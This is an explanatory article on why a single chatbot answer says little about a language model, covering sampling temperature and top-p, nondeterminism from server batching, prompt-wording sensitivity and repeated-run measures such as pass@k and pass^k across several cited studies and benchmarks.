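# Sampling randomness, prompt wording and what a single anecdote shows about a language model

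## What is one answer from a language model a sample of?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, choosing most pieces partly at random. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people often compare them, usually by hand and with only a question or two. In Dartmouth's *Classroom Activity*, for example, a teaching exercise of 10 to 30 minutes, students send one prompt (the text that a user gives a model) to two models side by side, look over the answers and say which model they prefer.

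Suppose someone asks two chatbots when a train arrives if it leaves at 21:50 and the journey takes 3 hours 25 minutes. One replies 01:15, which is right, and the other replies 00:15. Someone posts a screenshot of both answers on social media as proof that the first chatbot has the better model. The screenshot is accurate, but it shows only one answer from each chatbot, and each could have given other answers to that question and to similar ones.

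### From probabilities to an answer

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* describes generation as a loop. The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The loop ends when the software picks a special stop token or the answer reaches a length limit.

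Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate one step of text generation with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their toy model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software draws at random in those proportions, it continues the phrase with "all" a little under half the time and with "that" about one time in twelve.

Temperature is a setting that controls how often the draw lands on less likely tokens; a higher temperature gives more varied output. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the chance of "all" in the toy example rises to 0.58 and that of "that" falls to 0.02, while at T = 2 the chances are 0.35 and 0.15.

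At temperature zero, a model always takes the most likely token. In theory this gives the same response every time, as Columbia University's *COMS 4705* lecture notes point out, but in practice identical answers are not guaranteed, according to *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026). Even identical answers would not show that the model strongly favored one response, because the single output at temperature zero hides the spread of probabilities, as Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. A token chosen at 0.51 over another at 0.49 looks the same in the output as one chosen at 0.99 over another at 0.01.

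Each token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so one unlikely draw early on can change the whole answer. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) prints ten answers that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave to one logic puzzle. Keira, Clarissa and Olive come from different families. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The puzzle asks which of the three has an older brother, and the answer is Clarissa. Two of the ten responses name her from the start, two name Keira first but arrive at Clarissa while explaining why, and the other six settle on Keira or on nobody. The experimenters chose a temperature of 1 so that the answers would visibly differ, and GPT-4 is an old model, so the example is no guide to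 how much a current chatbot varies. It does show variation that a person who asks only once cannot see. The one answer that the paper shows by itself, for comparison with the ten, is wrong.

A run is one answer that a model generates for one prompt in a fresh conversation. The conversation has to be fresh because earlier messages are part of the text from which the model computes its probabilities. The pass rate is the share of runs that would succeed if the model were given the same prompt very many times. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same distinction in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, where it calls a run a "trial" and stresses that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. A pass rate can't be observed directly, only estimated. The ten GPT-4 answers give an estimate of 0.2 or 0.4 for the puzzle, depending on whether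 an answer that contradicts itself before reaching Clarissa counts as a success.

Sampling variation is the difference between runs of the same model on exactly the same prompt. It can be large for a single answer even when scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) hardly move, because those scores are averages and chance largely cancels out over many questions. A screenshot of one answer shows a single try. For a question with a pass rate of 0.5, the score on a single try has a standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, of 50 points. Over 100 such questions, the standard deviation of the average score is 5 points, and over 1,000 it is under 2. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of each model in an Arabic-centric family on every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one percentage point. The benchmark that varied the most, with a mean standard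 deviation of 3.1 points, has only 100 questions.

### Other wordings, other tasks, other settings

The person with the train question could have typed it in dozens of ways, so the version they typed can be seen as one draw from a pool of possible wordings. Wording variation is the difference in pass rate between prompts that ask the same thing in different words, and its measured size ranges from negligible to very large. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, allowed for it by using a model to reword the questions, which gave up to ten versions of each of 222 questions and 2,131 prompts for every model tested.

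Repeating the same prompt measures sampling noise but not the effect of wording, so a chatbot that gives the same answer ten times out of ten may still give a different one to a differently worded question. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows a related limit of repetition in models that grade other models' answers. In a pilot with 20 responses, the judge model gave exactly the same scores both times, so the usual reliability coefficient was a perfect 1.000, as it would have been however bad the judge was.

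One answer is also a sample of the model's performance on a wider task. Few people care about this one train; they care about timetables, arithmetic with hours and minutes, or whether the chatbot is good at planning a trip. For formal tests, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions as draws from a larger, unseen population. *New Report*, an overview by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions.

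Two tasks with the same average score can differ in how much a single try shows. In an example from the NIST overview, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one made of word problems about small tables of data and the other of logical statements to judge valid or invalid. Compared with the logic problems, the models' results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. So a single try at a table problem is a fairly good guide to that same problem and a worse guide to the next one.

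An answer also comes from one configuration, meaning the model version, the system prompt (instructions that a chatbot's operator puts before the user's text) and the settings. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, recommends recording the temperature and related sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the date and the exact model identifier, but a screenshot usually shows little more than a product name. The available settings also vary by model. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sets and offers a choice of effort levels instead. Engineers at Anthropic have observed anecdotally that pass rates in their tests of agents (models that work through a task over many steps with tools) fluctuate with the time of day, probably because response times change with traffic. *Reliability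 Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a failure rate should be reported with a dated and versioned description of the measurement, not as a property of the model alone.

### One try at a made-up model

The table below shows invented pass rates for a model on three wordings of the train question. The last column gives the chance that one of two runs of the same wording is right and the other is wrong, which is 2 × p × (1 − p) for a pass rate p.

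| Wording | Pass rate | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "A train leaves at 21:50 and the journey takes 3 hours 25 minutes. When does it arrive?" | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| "If I catch the 21:50 and it's 3 h 25 min to my stop, when do I get there?" | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| "21:50 train, 3h25, arrival?" | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Someone who types the first wording will probably post a success, and someone who types the third will probably post a failure. Both are reporting honestly on the same model. If users pick among the wordings at random, a single try succeeds half the time, just as it would for a model with a pass rate of 0.5 on every wording.

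The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single pass-or-fail result with an overall chance of 0.5 is 0.25. This is the sum of the average variance within a wording, p × (1 − p), which is 0.143, and the variance of the three pass rates around their mean, which is 0.107. Sampling therefore accounts for 57% of the variance of a single result and wording for 43%. You can't estimate this split from one result. Ten runs of the first wording would produce about nine successes, which is an accurate estimate for that wording but well above the question's average of 0.5 over the three wordings.

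A model can also be consistent without being successful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The pass rates in the table give scores of 0.64, 0 and 0.64, so the wording that nearly always fails is as consistent as the one that nearly always works.

### Can, usually does, does more often

People who post a screenshot may mean that the model can behave a certain way, that it usually does, or that it does so more often than another model. The screenshot is much stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others.

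One success is strong evidence that a model can do a task, provided that a lucky guess is unlikely, because the claim is only that the pass rate is above zero. A failure is weak evidence against it. With a pass rate of 0.1, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, and most people stop long before ten. Anthropic's guide calls the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and recommends it for products where one good solution is enough. It also warns that when a leading model fails all of a hundred attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

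The claim that a model "usually does this" is about how high its pass rate is, normally across more than one wording. Anthropic's guide measures this kind of consistency with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which falls quickly as k grows. A model with a pass rate of 0.75 gets three out of three only 42% of the time, and one with 0.9 gets ten out of ten only 35% of the time. So a model can succeed once and still be maddening to use. *SlopBench* makes the same point about style, where one polished text doesn't show whether the next nine attempts will begin with the same line. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues found that people without AI expertise "over-generalized from single data points" when writing prompts. Some stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted appeared once, and others dropped a promising prompt after one failure.

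The claim in the train screenshot is the third one, which involves two unknown pass rates. The evidence for it is a single case where one model succeeded and another failed on the same prompt. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models for *Beyond One Output*. One called it "a huge problem" that a single output from one model could equally have come from another. Several routinely look at five to ten outputs before they form a view. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times, before programmatic access was available.

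Only the second and third claims need more evidence than the screenshot provides, so the rest of the discussion is about them. A contrast between two answers can arise even when the models are identical. If two copies of the made-up model each answer the second wording, one will be right and the other wrong in half of all tries.

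## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

Two copies of one model can give different answers to the same prompt because the software deliberately chooses tokens at random. Rounding errors in the arithmetic can also change an answer, even at temperature zero. Other differences look random but come from instructions, stored information or settings that the user can't see.

### Random choice by design

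Suppose a chatbot has begun its reply to the train question with "It arrives at" and must now give the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each time is a single token and that the model gives the correct one, 01:15, a probability of 0.60. The table shows invented probabilities for this time and three wrong ones, and how common settings change them.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
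|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:15 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 00:15 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 01:05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 02:15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5 the software squares each probability, because the power 1/T is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025, and dividing each by their sum, 0.435, gives the figures in the table. At temperature 2 it takes square roots instead. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the ratios between their probabilities change. The right time is 2.4 times as likely as 00:15 at temperature 1, 5.8 times as likely at 0.5 and 1.5 times as likely at 2. The pass rate of this reply is therefore 0.83 at temperature 0.5 and 0.43 at temperature 2, and most chat apps don't show the temperature.

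Top-p, or nucleus, sampling removes unlikely tokens. The software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds p, and draws only from that set (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic CHAOS*). With p = 0.9, the two most likely times are not enough, because their probabilities add up to only 0.85. The third brings the total to 0.95, so the software drops 02:15 and rescales the probabilities of the other three. If a single token has a probability above 0.9, the software keeps only that token, and that step involves no chance.

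The top-p cutoff matters most in long answers. If a model has a 1% chance of choosing a token other than the most likely one at each of 200 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With top-p at 0.9, it would always choose the most likely token at those steps. Most of these less likely choices only swap one harmless word for another, but some change the conclusion.

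Suppose that in 70% of runs, a model begins its reply to the train question by adding up the hours and minutes, and reaches the right time in 95% of those runs. In the other 30%, it states a time immediately, then justifies whatever time it stated, and is right in 40% of those runs. The overall pass rate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785, and more than four fifths of the failures come from the runs that began with a time. The token that separated the two kinds of run determined only whether the working came before the answer, and was not itself an error.

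In agents, a different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer asking a support agent for a refund. One run might ask a clarifying question, another might look up the account, and a third might pass the case to a human. The result of each action goes into the model's next input, so the runs diverge further. Hydari and Iqbal also calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish that no model would produce, but the number helps explain why long answers seldom repeat word for word.

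The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output depends entirely on its starting value, or seed. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a run with the same seed, model, input text and arithmetic would produce the same tokens. However, keeping the arithmetic the same is harder than it sounds.

### What is left at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a machine keeps only three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250. Real chips keep more digits but still round. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

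The lab found that a common explanation for the varying answers was incomplete. Many engineers had blamed this rounding together with the parallel design of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models. They reasoned that thousands of cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the sums come out slightly different each time. But when the lab's engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result every time, and the calculations behind an answer normally include no step that depends on which core finishes first.

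Researchers traced the variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software divides long sums into blocks in a way that depends on how many requests are in the batch. When the server is busier, batches are bigger, so the numbers are added in a different order and rounded slightly differently. No text leaks from one user to another. The same set of requests would always produce the same outputs, but users can't control what others send.

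The engineers ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then diverged in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

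Counting different texts overstates how much the answers disagreed. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the sentence are true, and the engineers didn't grade the rest. The test covers only one prompt and one model, but it shows convincingly that batching can account for all the variation at temperature zero, since the variation disappeared once the cause was removed. The fix slows processing. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the default software and 42 seconds with the faster of the lab's two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models on servers, adopted the same approach later that month.

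Rounding changes the chosen token only when two candidates are almost equally probable. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with probabilities of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". A tiny change in rounding can reverse their order, and the recipe then continues differently. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that researchers have seen the effect in final answers and code as well as wording.

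Joshi and colleagues also cite measurements by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests at temperature zero could change by double-digit percentages from one run to the next. They cite the same work and a study by Kaikaus and colleagues as finding that final answers, such as the chosen option or number, are often much more stable than the text around them.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that rounding also matters above temperature zero, because it shifts the probabilities even when the chosen token stays the same. For one person judging a chatbot, the effect is probably tiny. In the recipe example, the shift of 0.001 would change about one draw in a thousand at temperature 1, while the random draw itself picks "butter" about half the time.

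Thinking Machines Lab treats this variation as a fault that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model is a distribution over answers and that forcing one fixed answer per prompt hides how often it would fail. The two positions concern different uses. Identical outputs help engineers find bugs and train models. Someone evaluating a model needs the frequencies of right and wrong answers to stay stable, which Joshi and colleagues call distributional reproducibility.

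### Differences that only look random

The text a user types is only part of what the model receives. Hydari and Iqbal list other things that can differ between two apparently identical requests, including the current time, retrieved documents, memories saved from earlier conversations and the available tools. The model also receives the operator's system prompt. If one person has told a chatbot to keep replies short and another hasn't, the first may get only a time in answer to the train question while the second gets a full calculation, with very different chances of being right.

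Answers can also differ because of how a service runs the model. It may route some requests to a smaller, cheaper model, or change the reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before answering. The same open model can behave differently on different companies' servers because some store its numbers with less precision. Joshi and colleagues note that providers may put a new version behind an old name without announcing it, and that OpenAI gives developers a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes. Changes to the surrounding product can make results worse even if the model stays the same, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

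Repeating a prompt averages out random draws but not these differences. Suppose one person's saved instructions give the train question a pass rate of 0.9 and another's give it 0.5. If each asked ten times in fresh conversations, they could get about nine and five right answers and report different results for the same chatbot, even though both tested it carefully. Routing can also look like chance. If a service sends half its requests to a model with a pass rate of 0.95 and half to one with 0.25, the user sees a pass rate of 0.6 and can't tell from right and wrong answers alone that there are two models.

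Hydari and Iqbal classify these causes but don't measure them, so it is unclear how much each one contributes in ordinary chatbots. Most existing measurements come from researchers who kept the settings fixed and repeated the same prompt.

### How often repeated answers agree

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked each of their models every question in MMLU-Redux, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times out of ten, whether or not that option was right.

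Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), were typically consistent on 50% to 85% of the questions. Three medium-sized models, with 50 to 80 billion parameters, were consistent on 96% to 99% at their best temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the small models' average from 69% to 32%, but the share for Llama 3.3 70B, a medium-sized model from Meta, fell only from 98% to 94%.

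A model's total score can hide this variation. At temperature 1.0, the basic version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was consistent on just 11% of the questions, yet its accuracy over the ten rounds had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. It got roughly the same number of questions right each time, but they were different questions.

These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and a multiple-choice answer is easier to repeat than an essay. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that the larger models may have seen some of the questions in training, which would make them look steadier than they are. Nine out of ten doesn't mean certainty either, since a question with a pass rate of 0.9 would pass at least nine times in 74% of ten-run trials. Ten runs is far fewer than the 100 per question that a Wharton School team used to study prompt wording.

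Open-ended prompts have no correct multiple-choice letter, so Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how far apart answers were in meaning. They collected 190,000 texts, 50 from each of 38 models for each of 100 prompts, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They used a small program to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and defined the distance between two texts as one minus the similarity of their lists.

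Two responses from the same model to the same prompt were 0.197 apart on average, and the averages for individual models ran from 0.134 to 0.273. Two responses from different models were between 0.159 and 0.388 apart, depending on the pair. The ranges overlap, so a gap of 0.2 between two answers is ordinary for a single model and is weak evidence that two models differ. A small gap can also matter, because two replies that differed only in an arrival time would probably come out very close even if only one was right.

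### Agents and long tasks

Agents can vary more because they take more steps. For this reason, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the pass^k measure in *τ-bench*, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k tries at a task. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved fewer than half of the benchmark's customer-service tasks. In the retail tasks, it succeeded on all of eight tries less than 25% of the time.

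*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests a voice assistant in a car, with a simulated driver making the requests. The agent has 58 tools, for jobs such as navigation and climate control, and 19 rules to follow. It tries each of the 240 tasks three times. In 50 of them the request is ambiguous, and the agent has to work out what the driver means or ask. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 68% of these (34 tasks) at least once but only 36% (18 tasks) every time, so it both succeeded and failed on 16 of the 50. Averaged across all three types of task, the best model's rate of success on every try was 54%. Some of the variation comes from the other language models in the test, which play the driver and judge whether the agent followed seven of the rules.

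Newer models still show the gap. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on CAR-bench with their default prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 75.6% of tasks on a single try, against 71.9% for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. But GLM-5.2 solved more tasks on all three tries, 62.8% against 59.9%. Both margins are small for a test of this size, but they show that the better model on one try isn't necessarily the more dependable one. Similarly, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that, in a test of four models, evaluations with one run per question put the models in a different order 29.3% of the time.

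Wu and colleagues also measured how much the text around a model matters. They wrote a library of rules and procedures and refined it by comparing successful and failed runs, leaving the model unchanged. With this library, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on all three tries for 70% of a hidden set of CAR-bench tasks, a relative gain of 40% over the baseline. They designed the library for this kind of test, so an ordinary system prompt would probably help less.

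Small failure rates compound over long tasks. If an agent must get n steps right, each with the same success rate p, and errors are independent and can't be corrected, it completes the task with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right fails nearly two in three 100-step tasks if a single error is fatal. Cutting its error rate per step to a tenth raises its success rate on those tasks from 37% to 90%. Multiplying per-step success rates this way often underestimates how well agents do, because they can recover from errors. For example, a coding agent can read an error message and fix its mistake. The calculation fits CAR-bench better, because a wrong action there counts as a failure even if the agent later corrects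 it. The benchmark is this strict because an unexpected movement in a car could distract the driver. At 97% accuracy per action, a nine-action task, the longest in the benchmark, would succeed 76% of the time.

### Pass rates near 0 and near 1

If GPT-5.5 had the same pass rate of 0.756 on every CAR-bench task, it would succeed on all three tries 43% of the time, fail all three 1.5% of the time and get mixed results 55% of the time. Its actual results were 60%, 12% and 28%. So it nearly always gets many tasks right and some tasks wrong, with a minority in between. The table shows the same pattern for other models.

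| Model and test | Consistently right | Mixed | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice, temperature 1.0 | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, multiple choice, temperature 1.0 | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5, all CAR-bench tasks | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| GLM-5.2, all CAR-bench tasks | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5, ambiguous CAR-bench tasks | 36% | 32% | 32% |

For the multiple-choice rows, "consistently" means the model chose the same option in at least nine of ten runs. For CAR-bench, it means the result was the same in all three runs. Neither definition gives an exact count of the in-between cases. The first can overcount them, because a model that picks a different wrong option each time lands in the mixed column even though its pass rate is zero. Using only three runs can undercount them, since a task with a pass rate of 0.9 passes all three 73% of the time and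 so usually looks certain.

For capable models on short questions, most pass rates seem to be close to 0 or 1, but this split isn't universal. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model running at a high temperature, gave mixed results on half of the questions. Long tasks also tend to push pass rates towards the middle. For example, a task with 70 steps, each with a 0.99 chance of success, has a pass rate of about 0.5.

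One run is a good guide to the next if the prompt's pass rate is near 0 or 1, but little better than chance if it is near 0.5. A single answer doesn't show which kind of prompt produced it. If a second run with the same settings gives a different result, the pass rate is neither 0 nor 1. A matching result shows much less, since two runs agree half the time even at a pass rate of 0.5.

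## How much does the wording of the prompt change the result?

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's results to change when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. In the made-up train example, the pass rate was 0.9 when the question was a full sentence and 0.1 when it was a note of a few words. The table shows four kinds of change that researchers use to measure prompt sensitivity.

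| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Words and sentence structure | "When does it arrive?" becomes "What time does it get in?" |
| Politeness | Tone | "Please tell me" becomes "I order you to tell me" |
| Format | Layout, punctuation or labels | Options A to D become options 1 to 4 |
| Order of options | Position of each choice | 01:15 moves from first place to last |

Systematic measurements of how prompts affect large language models' results appeared in 2023 and 2024. Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka showed that reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can bias a model's choice, according to *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026).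 *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a science test on which switching the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models. Later work gives a better idea of the usual size of the effect than the 76-point maximum.

### "Please" and "I order you"

In March 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School published *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, which tested whether polite prompts get better answers. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, questions from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science test.

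The researchers wrote four versions of the prompt. One asked for the correct answer and specified how to phrase the reply, and another left out that format instruction. The polite version began with "Please" and the commanding version with "I order you to", and both kept the format instruction. The researchers ran every question 100 times in each version, at temperature zero and with the same system prompt.

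A hundred runs give a good estimate of the pass rate on each question, but the score for the whole test also depends on how high a pass rate counts as knowing the answer. The full paper, *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), uses three thresholds. The table shows its figures for GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini at each threshold when the prompt included the format instruction.

| Required share of correct runs | Suitable when | GPT-4o's lead, in points (95% interval) |
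|---|---|---|
| 51% | The user asks repeatedly and takes the majority answer | 6.6 (−1.5 to 14.6) |
| 90% | The user accepts about as many errors as from a person | 3.0 (−5.1 to 11.1) |
| 100% | The user can't accept any errors | 0.5 (−7.1 to 8.1) |

GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini almost disappears at the strictest threshold, 100%, although the lead is not statistically significant at any of the three thresholds. GPT-4o scored 17.7 points lower at 100% than at 51%, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.6 points lower. At 100%, GPT-4o beat random guessing by only 5.1 points and GPT-4o mini by only 4.5, both within the margin of error.

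The comparison with guessing can mislead. With four options, a single guess per question scores 25% on average. A model that knew nothing but always repeated the same option would also get about 25% of the questions right in all 100 runs, while one that guessed afresh each time would get almost none right in every run. At the 51% threshold, the models scored roughly 40% and a little under 50%, so they knew some of the answers.

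Politeness made almost no difference to the total scores. The only significant difference between the polite, commanding and plain formatted prompts involved GPT-4o mini and the commanding prompt. Leaving out the format instruction lowered the scores. On individual questions, the scores for "Please" and "I order you" could differ by as much as 60 points in either direction, but these differences cancelled out over the whole set.

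Chance can't easily explain a gap that large. If the runs are independent, the difference between two pass rates, each from 100 runs, has a standard deviation of at most about 7 points. Meincke and colleagues charted the ten largest gaps from a long list, which favors gaps that chance made larger, but that selection would not turn gaps of 20 points into gaps of 60.

Suppose a polite prompt succeeds 80% of the time on one question and a commanding prompt 20%, and that the rates are reversed on a second question, so the two prompts do equally well overall. Someone who tries each prompt once on the first question has a 64% chance of seeing only the polite one succeed and a 4% chance of seeing only the commanding one succeed. Running each prompt 100 times on that question would produce about 80 successes against 20, which is accurate for that question but doesn't show that politeness helps in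 general. Advice to offer a chatbot a tip, or to threaten it, has the same problem if it comes from a single question.

The swings may not be the same size in a chat app. At temperature zero, a small change in probabilities can turn a usually right answer into a usually wrong one. If adding "please" raised the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 and lowered a wrong option's from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer would flip at temperature zero, but the pass rate at temperature 1 would rise by only two points. GPQA Diamond is also unusually hard, so on many of its questions a model gives no option a clearly higher probability than the rest.

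### Rewording the question itself

The Wharton team changed only the sentence around each question, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, on random subsets of four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions with one answer), TruthfulQA (factual questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school math word problems) and MATH-500 (harder math problems).

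GPT-4.1 mini, another OpenAI model, wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. They generated the answers deterministically so that random sampling would not affect the comparison.

Asking each question in several wordings gives three measures of accuracy. Strict accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right in every wording. Expected accuracy is the share of wordings it gets right, averaged over all questions. Any-wording accuracy is the share of questions it gets right in at least one wording. Suppose a test has three questions with five wordings each, and a model gets all five wordings of one question right, three of another and none of the last. Its strict accuracy is 33%, its expected accuracy 53% and its any-wording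 accuracy 67%.

Any-wording accuracy indicates what a model can do, and strict accuracy indicates whether a user can rely on it without thinking about phrasing. Expected accuracy estimates how often it succeeds for someone who picks a wording at random.

Expected accuracy was usually within 5 points of the score on the original wordings and never more than 7.3 points away. Results on individual questions were much less stable.

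| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Expected accuracy | Questions where the result differed between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 55.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.9% | 47.2% |

Gains on some questions cancel out losses on others, as they did with politeness. In the most extreme case, Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA whether the researchers used the original wordings or took the majority result over all the wordings, even though the two results differed on 23% of the questions.

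The last column of the table overstates how often the models switched between right and wrong, because on the factual tests it also counts changes to or from declining to answer. Qwen 3 1.7B got about 1% of SimpleQA right, so nearly all of its changes must be between a wrong answer and no answer.

Some differences may also come from faulty paraphrases. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that both asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test. If 4% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five paraphrases, 18% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. That is more than the share of GSM8K questions on which GPT-4.1's results differed, although a faulty paraphrase doesn't always change the answer. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check, with several judges, left their conclusions unchanged.

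In some cases, any-wording accuracy was about 30 points higher than accuracy on the original wording. Faghih and colleagues take this to mean that models often know an answer but fail to retrieve it. However, the measure is generous because it rises with the number of wordings tried, just as pass@k rises with the number of attempts.

To test for hidden knowledge, researchers had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six gave more correct answers, but most of these also gave many more wrong ones because they declined less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Only GPT-4.1 improved without this increase in errors, going from 39.4% to 41.8% correct with wrong answers almost unchanged. The evidence for hidden knowledge is therefore fairly weak.

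Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more accurate and more stable across wordings. Letting a model reason at length before answering also improved both, but some instability remained. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so current chatbots may well be steadier than the models tested.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, found a similar pattern for multiple-choice questions. It tested 34 models on six benchmarks, using the original and five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions. Depending on the benchmark, the models on average gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions and three different answers to 1.6–4.8%.

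Most models scored higher on the original wordings than on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases and one did better. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the original questions during training, since older benchmarks tended to show the effect more. That correlation, across six benchmarks, was not significant. The study also lacked the human check that Faghih and colleagues made, so slightly less clear paraphrases could explain part of the drop.

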